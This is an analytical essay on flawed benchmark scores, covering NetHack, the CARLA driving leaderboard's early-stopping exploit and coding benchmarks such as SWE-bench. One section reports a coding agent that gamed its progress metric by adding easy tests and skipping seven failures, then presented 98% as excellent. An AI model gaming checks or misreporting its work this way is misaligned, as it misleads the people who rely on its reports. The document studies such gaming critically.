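*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a blog post reviewing the environment for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, rejects the score more firmly than the organisers did. It points out that monsters never run out, so an agent that maximised its score perfectly would never finish the game. This is a decisive objection to training on the score alone. It applies less directly to the 2021 rule, which ranked entrants first by ascensions (wins), so a perfect entrant would have ascended.

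The review also considers BALROG's progression too sparse to use as a training reward, because an agent can play for a long time without reaching a new level. It proposes rewarding the agent for each map square it sees for the first time. New squares run out, so the agent must eventually go down to find more, and a fixed bonus for ascending would make winning the best strategy. In the reviewers' experience, agents trained this way got significantly deeper and did not stay near the entrance. But they describe this as a qualitative observation, and their final experiment measured only a modest improvement, which was in the number of squares seen rather than in progress towards winning. The number of squares seen is also a proxy, since a good player doesn't need to see every square.

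Agents have meanwhile improved a great deal on BALROG's measure. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that had happened to them. The best single run reached 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. The researchers also let an agent keep its log while playing five games in a row in the same dungeon, and the best game in such a series reached 40.8%. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.57% from 2024, which was an average over several games. In the series, the agent could also look up what had killed it in the previous game.

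Ryan and colleagues count two wins by hand-written bots on an older version of the game, so the review was wrong to say that no non-human agent had ever ascended. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on a public server on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 turns, the first recorded win by a language model. The model wrote its own harness, the software that connected it to the game, and could consult NetHack's source code.

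Under the 2021 rule, one ascension would outrank every median score in the contest. But Astra had easier conditions than the 2021 entrants. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the strong roles, and needed three attempts, whereas they had to play every role hundreds of times. Three games are also too few to estimate its win rate.

Most agents have still never ascended, so researchers still need some measure of partial progress. A month after Astra's win, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used the in-game score again in *Agent Plasticity*, and also reported the deepest level reached. They let agents revise their own notes and tools between rounds of ten games. Over 40 revisions, the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. Even the highest average is only half the minimum score for a win. Reporting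 depth as well is a sensible precaution, because camping raises the score but not the depth.

Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis no longer need either number, because their search system wins often enough that they can measure it by the share of games won. In November 2026 they reported that it can find a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, the numbers that fix the game's random events. The system searches many possible courses of a game for one that ends in ascension, so it does not face the same test as an agent with a single life.

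## The CARLA driving leaderboard: a higher score for stopping early

On the CARLA leaderboard, which ranks self-driving programs, quitting a route early raised the score. The program that won the 2024 contest parked its car on purpose after about 2.1 km, on routes that averaged more than 10 km. Some agents in the NetHack Challenge also quit a game once they had enough points, but they did it to save time for the next game.

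CARLA is a driving simulator in which researchers can test situations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage on real roads. In CARLA's description of the leaderboard task, an agent must drive from a given point to a destination with only a rough description of the route. The routes run through cities, suburbs and countryside, in sun, rain and fog, by day and by night. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard introduced 38 new types of difficult situations, such as merging into fast traffic or using the oncoming lane to pass a construction site. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that each public practice route contains around 100 of these situations. For the official ranking, entrants submit their software to a server, which runs it on secret routes. One track allows only sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners, and the other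 adds a detailed map.

### How version 2.0 scored a drive

The organisers wanted cars that arrive and that drive safely on the way, so they multiplied a measure of one by a measure of the other. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define the driving score for a route as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed and $P$ is a penalty factor. $P$ starts at 1, and each infraction of type $j$ multiplies it by $p_j$. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The leaderboard ranks entrants by their average score over all routes.

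If an agent parks and does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time, the leaderboard closes the route and moves on to the next one, but doesn't count this as an infraction. Parking early can even avoid a penalty. The leaderboard penalizes a car for driving much more slowly than the traffic around it, but applies this penalty only each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that parks before completing the first quarter never receives it.

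### The best place to stop

A car that keeps driving gains distance steadily, but each further infraction takes a fixed share of everything it has earned so far. Zimmerlin and colleagues, a team from the University of Tübingen that entered the 2024 contest, worked out where these two effects balance. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometres and $I$ the share of the penalty factor that survives each kilometre. If infractions come at a steady rate, a car that stops after a fraction $x$ of the route can expect a score of

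$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

To find the maximum, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{x} + L\ln I = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}.$$

The team used 10.295 km for $L$, the average length of the test routes, and estimated from practice routes that its own car had an $I$ of 0.43. That is roughly what a car would get by hitting 1.65 other vehicles per kilometre and committing no other infraction. The best stopping point is then 11.5% of the way along the route. The formula gives these scores:

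| Distance driven | Share of the route | Penalty factor left | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 2 km | 19.4% | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 3 km | 29.1% | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 48.6% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km (finish) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Stopping after 1.18 km scores about 250 times as much as finishing.

The best distance to drive is $xL = -1/\ln I$ kilometres, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. At that distance the penalty factor is $1/e$, or about 0.37, however good the driver is. Two collisions with other vehicles reduce the factor to 0.36, so a car gets its highest score by driving until it has about two crashes' worth of infractions and then parking, though a better car goes further before it reaches that point.

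Finishing is the best strategy only if the car's penalty factor would still be above 0.37 at the end of the route. On a 10.295 km route, $I$ must therefore be above $e^{-1/10.295} \approx 0.907$. This allows fewer than about two collisions on a whole route, which has a hundred or so difficult situations. No entrant on the leaderboard was close to that in 2024. PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that reads the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator and is used to train learning systems, probably was good enough. On the practice routes it completed 92% of the distance and kept an average penalty factor of 0.44.

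The formula treats infractions as if they built up smoothly, but real ones happen one at a time, and some drives have few by luck. If the car's only infractions were vehicle collisions that happened at random, at the same average rate of 1.65 per kilometre, the average penalty factor after $d$ kilometres would be $e^{-0.4 \times 1.65\,d}$. The best distance would then be about 1.5 km, with an expected score of 5.4, against 0.1 at the finish. These numbers differ a little from the formula's, but stopping early still gives a higher score.

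The entrants' cars parked after a distance their builders had set, not because they had detected that they were driving dangerously. The distance that scored best still involved a couple of crashes. This weakens the defence of the rule that a car which crashes more than once per kilometre ought to park. The leaderboard was also meant to compare how well programs drive, and a parked car gives no further information about that.

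### The 2024 challenge

The winner, CarLLaVA, came from a team led by researchers at the self-driving company Wayve. It steered from camera images alone, using a vision model first trained on pictures and text from the internet. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that forcing the agent to stop a route early can maximise the driving score. The team's software tracked the distance travelled and, once the car had passed a set limit, stopped it when the steering angle was close to zero. This was to avoid parking in the middle of a junction, where other cars might hit it.

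The team tried four limits on the official server. It repeated two of them after the contest deadline to see how much the score varied:

| Stopping distance | Official score | Scores in three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 | | |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 | | |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 | 5.5, 6.8, 5.3 | 5.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 | 6.3, 6.3, 4.8 | 5.8 |

CarLLaVA won the sensor track with a score of 6.87, completing 18.08% of the route on average with a penalty factor of 0.42. The Tübingen team came second with 5.18. If CarLLaVA had stopped at 1,800 m, its score would have put it behind Tübingen, so the extra 300 m of driving appears to have decided the contest.

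Renz and colleagues conclude that the stopping distance has a big impact on the score. Stopping rather than driving on does make a big difference, but the differences between their four limits are probably mostly luck. The penalty factor can only fall as a car drives, so going from 1,800 m to 2,100 m can raise the score by at most about 17%, even if the car commits no further infractions. The reported rise was 53%. The repeat runs also suggest luck, since the means for 2,100 m and 2,400 m are almost equal and individual runs at a single limit differ by 1.5 points. The official winning score was a full point above the average for the same setting, and one of the six runs scored below Tübingen's 5.18. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to pick a lucky one, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

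Stopping early at all made a much larger difference. CarLLaVA's averages imply that it kept about 63% of its penalty factor per kilometre, compared with the 43% that the Tübingen team estimated for its own car, so CarLLaVA was clearly the better driver. According to the formula, its best stopping distance was 2.1 km, and its expected score for driving to the finish was about 0.8. It would probably have lost to its rivals if they had stopped early and it had not.

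The Tübingen team's entry was TransFuser++, a program that learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite. The team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km, rather than the theoretical 1.18 km, because the inputs to the formula were only estimates. The entry also won the map track, scoring 5.56 and completing 11.8% of the route.

On 20 public practice routes, which average 12.39 km, the team ran the same program with and without a stop after 1 km. In the first report on their entry, Zimmerlin and colleagues gave a score of 0.70 for driving on and 4.81 for stopping. The later version of the paper has a fuller comparison, with one model that had trained on data from the test town and one that had not:

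| Model | Stops after 1 km | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

(Each figure is an average over routes, so the driving score is not the product of the other two.)

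For the model trained on all towns, stopping early multiplied the score by more than five and cut the distance driven to a sixth. The driving program was the same, so the car drove no better. In the two rows without stopping, the model that had trained on the town drove further and had fewer infractions per kilometre, yet it scored slightly lower, 0.96 compared with 1.08. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it shows how little the score rewarded better driving on long routes, even when nobody was trying to exploit it.

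Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries on the leaderboard stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than about 18% of the route. But low completion doesn't by itself show that a program was designed to stop, since a car that gets stuck after a crash also completes little of its route. UniAD, another driving program that the team tested, had no stopping rule and still covered only 1.4% of the practice routes. In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues describe the program that won the map track in 2023, the year before CarLLaVA's win. It completed 8.5% of the route for a score of 3.5, and it could have either stopped on purpose or got stuck. CarLLaVA and TransFuser++ certainly stopped on purpose, because both teams described doing this.

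In both entries, the stopping rule was a few lines of code added to a trained driver. The neural networks had learned to imitate a teacher that tries to finish the route. People worked out the flaw in the score by hand and wrote the rule to exploit it, whereas the boat in CoastRunners learned to circle in the lagoon through training.

### Counting infractions per kilometre, or shortening the route

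Zimmerlin and colleagues did not only use the flaw. They called the incentive to stop counterproductive and proposed a replacement, the normalised driving score. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by $I$, the share of the penalty factor that survives one kilometre, instead of by the share that survives the whole drive:

$$\hat S(x) \approx 100\,x\,I.$$

If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, $I$ stays the same however far it drives, so its score rises linearly with distance and is highest at the finish. A car with an $I$ of 0.43 would score 4.9 if it stopped at 11.5% of the route and 43 if it finished.

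These scores are much higher than the old ones, so the team used harsher penalties in its tests to keep the scores in a similar range. For instance, hitting a pedestrian multiplied the penalty factor by 0.1 instead of 0.5. With these penalties, the model trained on all towns scored 4.94 if it drove on and 2.27 if it stopped after 1 km. The model that had not seen the test town scored 2.12 and 1.30. Both models therefore get a higher normalised score for driving on than for stopping, the opposite of the official result.

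Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) dealt with the same penalty by shortening the routes. Their benchmark, *Bench2Drive*, has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one difficult situation. They objected mainly to the noise in scores from a few long routes. Three drives that each cover 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1, which makes programs hard to compare. They also thought that the heavy punishment encouraged over-cautious driving. Short routes happen to remove the incentive to stop as well, because a best stopping distance of 1.18 km is far beyond the end of a 150 m route. TransFuser++ scored about 5 on the official leaderboard and 84 on Bench2Drive. The formula gives 88 for a car with an $I$ of 0.43 on a route that short, so much of the difference probably comes from the length of the routes rather than from easier driving, though the program had also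 seen Bench2Drive's towns in training.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a car finishes without any infraction, so a car that parks early gets no credit for that route. TransFuser++ scored 67%. However, Bench2Drive's short routes do not test whether a car can keep going for ten kilometres, which was a large part of what made Leaderboard 2.0 hard.

### The correction of March 2025

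CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* already contained the multiplied penalty, with the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs. But the first leaderboard had simpler situations, and stopping early raises the score only for cars that commit many infractions over a long route. The flaw probably mattered much more once version 2.0 made the driving harder.

The organisers had evidence of the flaw by June 2024, because the reports by the two leading teams both described early stopping. MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (2024), the notice on CARLA's website, praises the winner's "impressive score of 6.9" and announces a further award to the team for innovation. It does not mention that the car completed less than a fifth of the route. The organisers changed the rule nine months later.

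In the notice for version 2.1, the CARLA organisers explain that participants had learned over time that it was best to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route. The organisers considered this against the spirit of the leaderboard, because participants were trying "to find out the best possible moment to stop" instead of completing the route and improving their software. The organisers changed only the penalty, keeping the same routes and situations, and warned against comparing scores from the two versions.

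They did not adopt the normalised score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give a new formula for the penalty factor instead:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is again the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient for how serious they are. The notice calls the new penalty linear. Strictly, it is the sum in the denominator that grows linearly, and the penalty factor is its reciprocal.

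| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty factor after one, in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first infraction lowers the score by about as much under both rules, but later ones take a smaller share of it under the new one. At its estimated rate, the Tübingen car would have had about 17 vehicle collisions on a full route, which gives a penalty factor of 0.0002 under the old rule and 0.078 under the new one.

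At a steady rate of infractions, the new score always rises with distance. Let $K$ be the total of the coefficients that a car would collect over a whole route. After a fraction $x$ of the route it has collected $Kx$, so

$$S(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + Kx}, \qquad S'(x) = \frac{100}{(1+Kx)^2} > 0.$$

The slope is never negative, so stopping after a set distance no longer raises the average score. But the slope can become very small. For the car with 17 collisions per route, $K$ is 11.9, and it would score 4.9 by stopping at 11.5% of the route, 7.2 at the halfway point and 7.7 at the finish. Driving the second half adds only about half a point, which is less than the variation that Renz and colleagues saw between identical runs under the old rule. A team with such a car would therefore gain little from making it better at reaching the end.

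The new formula is also more lenient with a car that has already crashed many times. Under version 2.0, every collision with a vehicle cut the score by 40%. Under 2.1, the eleventh collision lowers the penalty factor from 0.125 to 0.115, a loss of only 8%. This leniency is a drawback, but a penalty that stayed at 40% per collision would again give bad drivers an incentive to park.

### When stopping can still pay

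The argument for version 2.1 assumes that danger is spread evenly along the route, and real routes are not like that. The following figures are calculations from the published formula, not results from entries. Suppose a car has driven half a route without an infraction and can either park or go on to the finish:

| What the car does | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks halfway | 50 | 50 |
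| Finishes, hitting one vehicle | 60 | 58.8 |
| Finishes, hitting one pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes, hitting two vehicles | 36 | 41.7 |

After the correction, a car can still lose points by finishing its route, though fewer than before. Two vehicle collisions have coefficients that total 1.4, so a car that finishes with two scores 100/2.4, or 41.7, which is less than it would have scored by stopping early.

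More generally, if $C(x)$ is the total of the coefficients that the car has collected by point $x$, the score is $100x/(1+C(x))$. Driving on raises it only while

$$C'(x) < \frac{C(x)}{x} + \frac{1}{x}.$$

Here $C'(x)$ is the rate of infractions on the next stretch of road, and $C(x)/x$ is the average rate so far. The condition always holds when the two rates are equal, so the correction works for a steady rate. It fails when the rate ahead exceeds the average so far by more than $1/x$. This margin shrinks as the car drives farther, so later in the route a smaller increase in the infraction rate is enough to make stopping score higher than continuing.

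To exploit this, a builder would need to know when danger is ahead. The test routes are secret, but the agent receives the coming turns and lane changes as instructions, and teams know which manoeuvres their cars handle badly. Renz and colleagues list merging at high speed among CarLLaVA's most common failures. A builder could program the car to park before the first fast merge if it had driven without infractions until then.

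Even on a route with evenly spread danger, a car could raise its score by stopping after a lucky start. If collisions come at random, the car that averages 17 per route will get through the first seventh without one on about one route in 11. Parking there scores 14.3. If it drove on, it would average about 15 more collisions and a final score of about 9. The car would need to detect its own collisions, and the motion sensors allowed by the rules should pick up most of them. The normalised score has a similar weakness, because it too gives 50 points for a clean half route and can give fewer for a complete route with many infractions in the second half.

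These strategies are more complicated than stopping after 1.5 km, and they gain less. But they show that a car can still score more by driving less, even though the correction dealt with the particular trick entrants had used. Organizers can easily check for this before a contest opens.

### Results under the new rule

There are few results under version 2.1, partly because the official server has been closed for long periods. It was not accepting submissions in December 2024, according to *ETA* (2025), and it was also inactive when Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues ran their tests for *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) went back to Leaderboard 1.0, which had far more entries to compare with.

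Koran and colleagues used the 20 public practice routes and the 2.1 formula, with no early stopping. They gave TransFuser++ an additional signal that estimates the risk of a collision, and averaged three runs of each version:

| Version of TransFuser++ | Route completed | Collisions per km | Penalty factor | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.29% | 1.65 | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuned with the risk signal | 41.89% | 1.61 | 0.217 | 5.07 |
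| Trained from scratch with the risk signal | 46.41% | 1.58 | 0.199 | 4.88 |

The original version collided about as often as the Tübingen team's estimate implied. If it had stopped after 1 km, it would have scored about 3.7 under the new formula, counting every collision as one with a vehicle and ignoring other infractions. It drove nearly 5 km on average, which gained it less than a point more. Under the old rule, driving that far instead of stopping would have lost it most of its score. The new formula therefore reversed the incentive to stop early, but only slightly for a driver of this skill.

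The version trained from scratch drove furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, but it scored below the fine-tuned one because it broke more of the other rules. The difference is only 0.19 points and could be due to chance. If it is real, it is a legitimate result of weighing distance against infractions, since neither car stopped on purpose.

Other researchers have kept the old penalty and added the Tübingen team's normalised score for long routes. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) does this, and Renz had led the team whose car won by stopping early. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for a successor to TransFuser++, and its results show how much the old score could understate an improvement. Without training on the test town, the new model completed 40% of the route, with a driving score of 3.52 and a normalised score of 4.04. With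 that training, it completed 72%, and its driving score rose by half, to 5.28, while its normalised score more than tripled, to 14.65.

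## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and usable code

On the CARLA leaderboard, partial credit for distance meant that a car could score higher by abandoning a route. Most coding benchmarks give no partial credit and count only finished tasks, which was the better measure in several of the earlier cases. But they use automatic tests to decide whether a task is finished, and code can pass every test without being good enough to use.

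### How SWE-bench scores an agent

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss software. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. To resolve the issue, someone submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers review it and either ask for improvements or merge it into the project's code.

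The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how the benchmark's builders turned this history into tasks. They looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they checked that those tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code.

An agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to edit the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two sets of tests decide the result, and the agent sees neither. One set checks whether the agent has fixed the issue, using tests that fail before the original fix and pass after it. The other checks whether the agent has broken something else, using tests that pass both before and after. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the reported score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

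The true objective is a change the maintainers would accept. Maintainers also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and its own tests. The hidden tests check what the code does, so they cover little of this.

### METR's 2025 study

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual review on 18 real issues. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python project with 100,000. Each issue had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue required a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats an emoji built from several characters as a single unit. The 26 test cases for this issue check the function's behavior but not its documentation.

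The agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, each for a different issue, and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
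|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours the original maintainers took per issue, so by this estimate the agent's passing changes still saved a good deal of work. The saving may be smaller, because the issues where the agent passed the tests may have been quicker than average to fix.

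METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, made these judgments, and METR describes the repair times as rough and subjective. The sample of four is also tiny. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, it would still contain none about one time in 16. A METR researcher advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects have unusually high standards. METR also spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and adding a reminder to write documentation might have removed one of the most common defects.

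Comparing the two columns is more informative than the zero. Apart from problems with core function, defects were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed. Passing was a sign that the code worked, but apparently not that it was free of other defects.

### What maintainers accepted

METR repeated the comparison with four project maintainers as reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change, and asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common defect among the passing changes in 2025.

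The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They often objected to style or violations of project standards, but they also found changes that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

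This is much stronger evidence than the 2025 study, though the comparison with people is still not quite fair. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, while the models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's *Notes* list no later maintainer study up to mid-November 2026, so the size of the gap for current models is uncertain.

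### Does the gap change the ranking?

Tests have practical advantages over review by maintainers. They run quickly, need no human reviewer, and can be reused on the next model by anyone. They also apply the same standard to every entrant, whereas METR's four reviewers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once merged.

Someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better can also ignore the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers, if the gap is equal for both agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents pass the tests on 70% and 60% of tasks, and that the share maintainers accept is 24 percentage points lower for each. The acceptance rates are then 46% and 36%, so the first agent still ranks higher. The ranking also stays the same if maintainers accept the same fraction of each agent's passing changes. METR does not object to using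 benchmarks to compare models.

In METR's data, however, the gap differed between models. METR converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
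| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranked second by test results but joint last by the maintainers' judgments, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had ranked below it on the tests. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks do not vary enough in length, so a difference between two minutes and six is weak evidence of a reversal by itself. But METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows GPT-5 as substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which makes the reversal plausible. The same model came first on both measures. Tests are probably adequate for separating a strong agent from a weak one, but a lead of a few points does little to show whose code the maintainers would prefer.

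### A moving denominator

The tests are the same for every entrant only if the entrants cannot change them. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer describes an agent that could change its tests. He had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent also wrote and collected the tests, and he told it to judge its progress by the number of passing tests divided by the total.

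This share can rise in two ways, as these invented numbers show:

| What the agent does | Passing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Fixes the bugs behind ten hard tests | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Adds 100 easy tests and fixes nothing | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| Adds 300 easy tests and fixes nothing | 380 | 400 | 95% |

With $f$ failing tests out of $n$, the share is $1 - f/n$. It approaches 100% as $n$ grows, even if $f$ never changes.

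The developer's agent passed 341 of 348 tests, or 98%, and called this an excellent result. It had set aside the other seven as too much work and looked for more tests that it could pass. The developer noticed because the word "skip" kept appearing in the agent's running commentary. When he asked why it was adding tests, the agent replied that they would cover more of the language, which is a legitimate reason. It admitted to gaming the score only after he told it to look at the denominator and the list of skipped tests. An admission after such a heavy hint is weak evidence of a motive, but the compiler had stopped improving in any case.

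The agent then agreed to fix the seven failures before adding any more tests, and it did. The developer had earlier considered forbidding any change to the tests, but decided against it after Google's Gemini responded that some early tests would turn out to be wrong. Reporting the number of failing tests next to the share that passed would have been a milder safeguard, since the number would have stayed at seven while the share went up.

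### SWE-bench Verified, from release to retirement

SWE-bench has a fixed list of tasks, so an agent can't lower its failure rate by adding tasks it can solve. But its tests could fail a correct solution. In one scikit-learn task, the tests required a warning whose exact wording was not in the issue.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. On 13 August 2024 they released 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score in OpenAI's tests was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. When announcing the new benchmark, OpenAI warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen some of the tasks.

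AI companies competed on SWE-bench Verified for the next 18 months. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competing for small leads. The scores also influenced customers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that they regularly appeared in launch posts and sales presentations, and cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that companies routinely considered outside benchmark scores when choosing a model.

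By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks, and announced the answer on 23 February in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

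- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the task had not asked for. The original fix in one case had dealt with three issues, and the agent saw only one of them.
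- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI had picked these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already at 81%.

Some models did have inside information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether models from three companies could reproduce information about the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, and Gemini needed only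 a task's ID. The fixes and tests were public on GitHub, so hiding the tests while the agent worked had not made SWE-bench Verified a true held-out evaluation. The narrow tests made this worse, since a model that recalled the required name would pass where an equally good programmer without that information would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. It may have had a strategic motive, as The Decoder suggests, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But the evidence also covers OpenAI's own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

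OpenAI objected that correct solutions could fail the tests and that memory could help a model pass. It did not raise the problem METR had found, that maintainers would refuse many of the changes that passed. Both criticisms can be true of the same score. A model that scores 60% may have fixed the reported problem in more than 60% of the tasks, but in far fewer produced a change that maintainers would accept.

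### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the AI company Scale AI released it with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. It uses the same kind of scoring, with hidden tests from the projects' own history. In July 2026, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the five-month-old recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

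*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in June 2026, that is designed to score mergeability. Open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. They spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. If a change meets all the blockers, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

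FrontierCode still runs hidden tests, but also checks for several of the defects in METR's table. To check the agent's own tests, the grading program runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Another check limits how many files and lines the agent may change. A language model judges style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

One task requires a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, each long warning would be split between two places, a flaw the maintainer had classed as a blocker.

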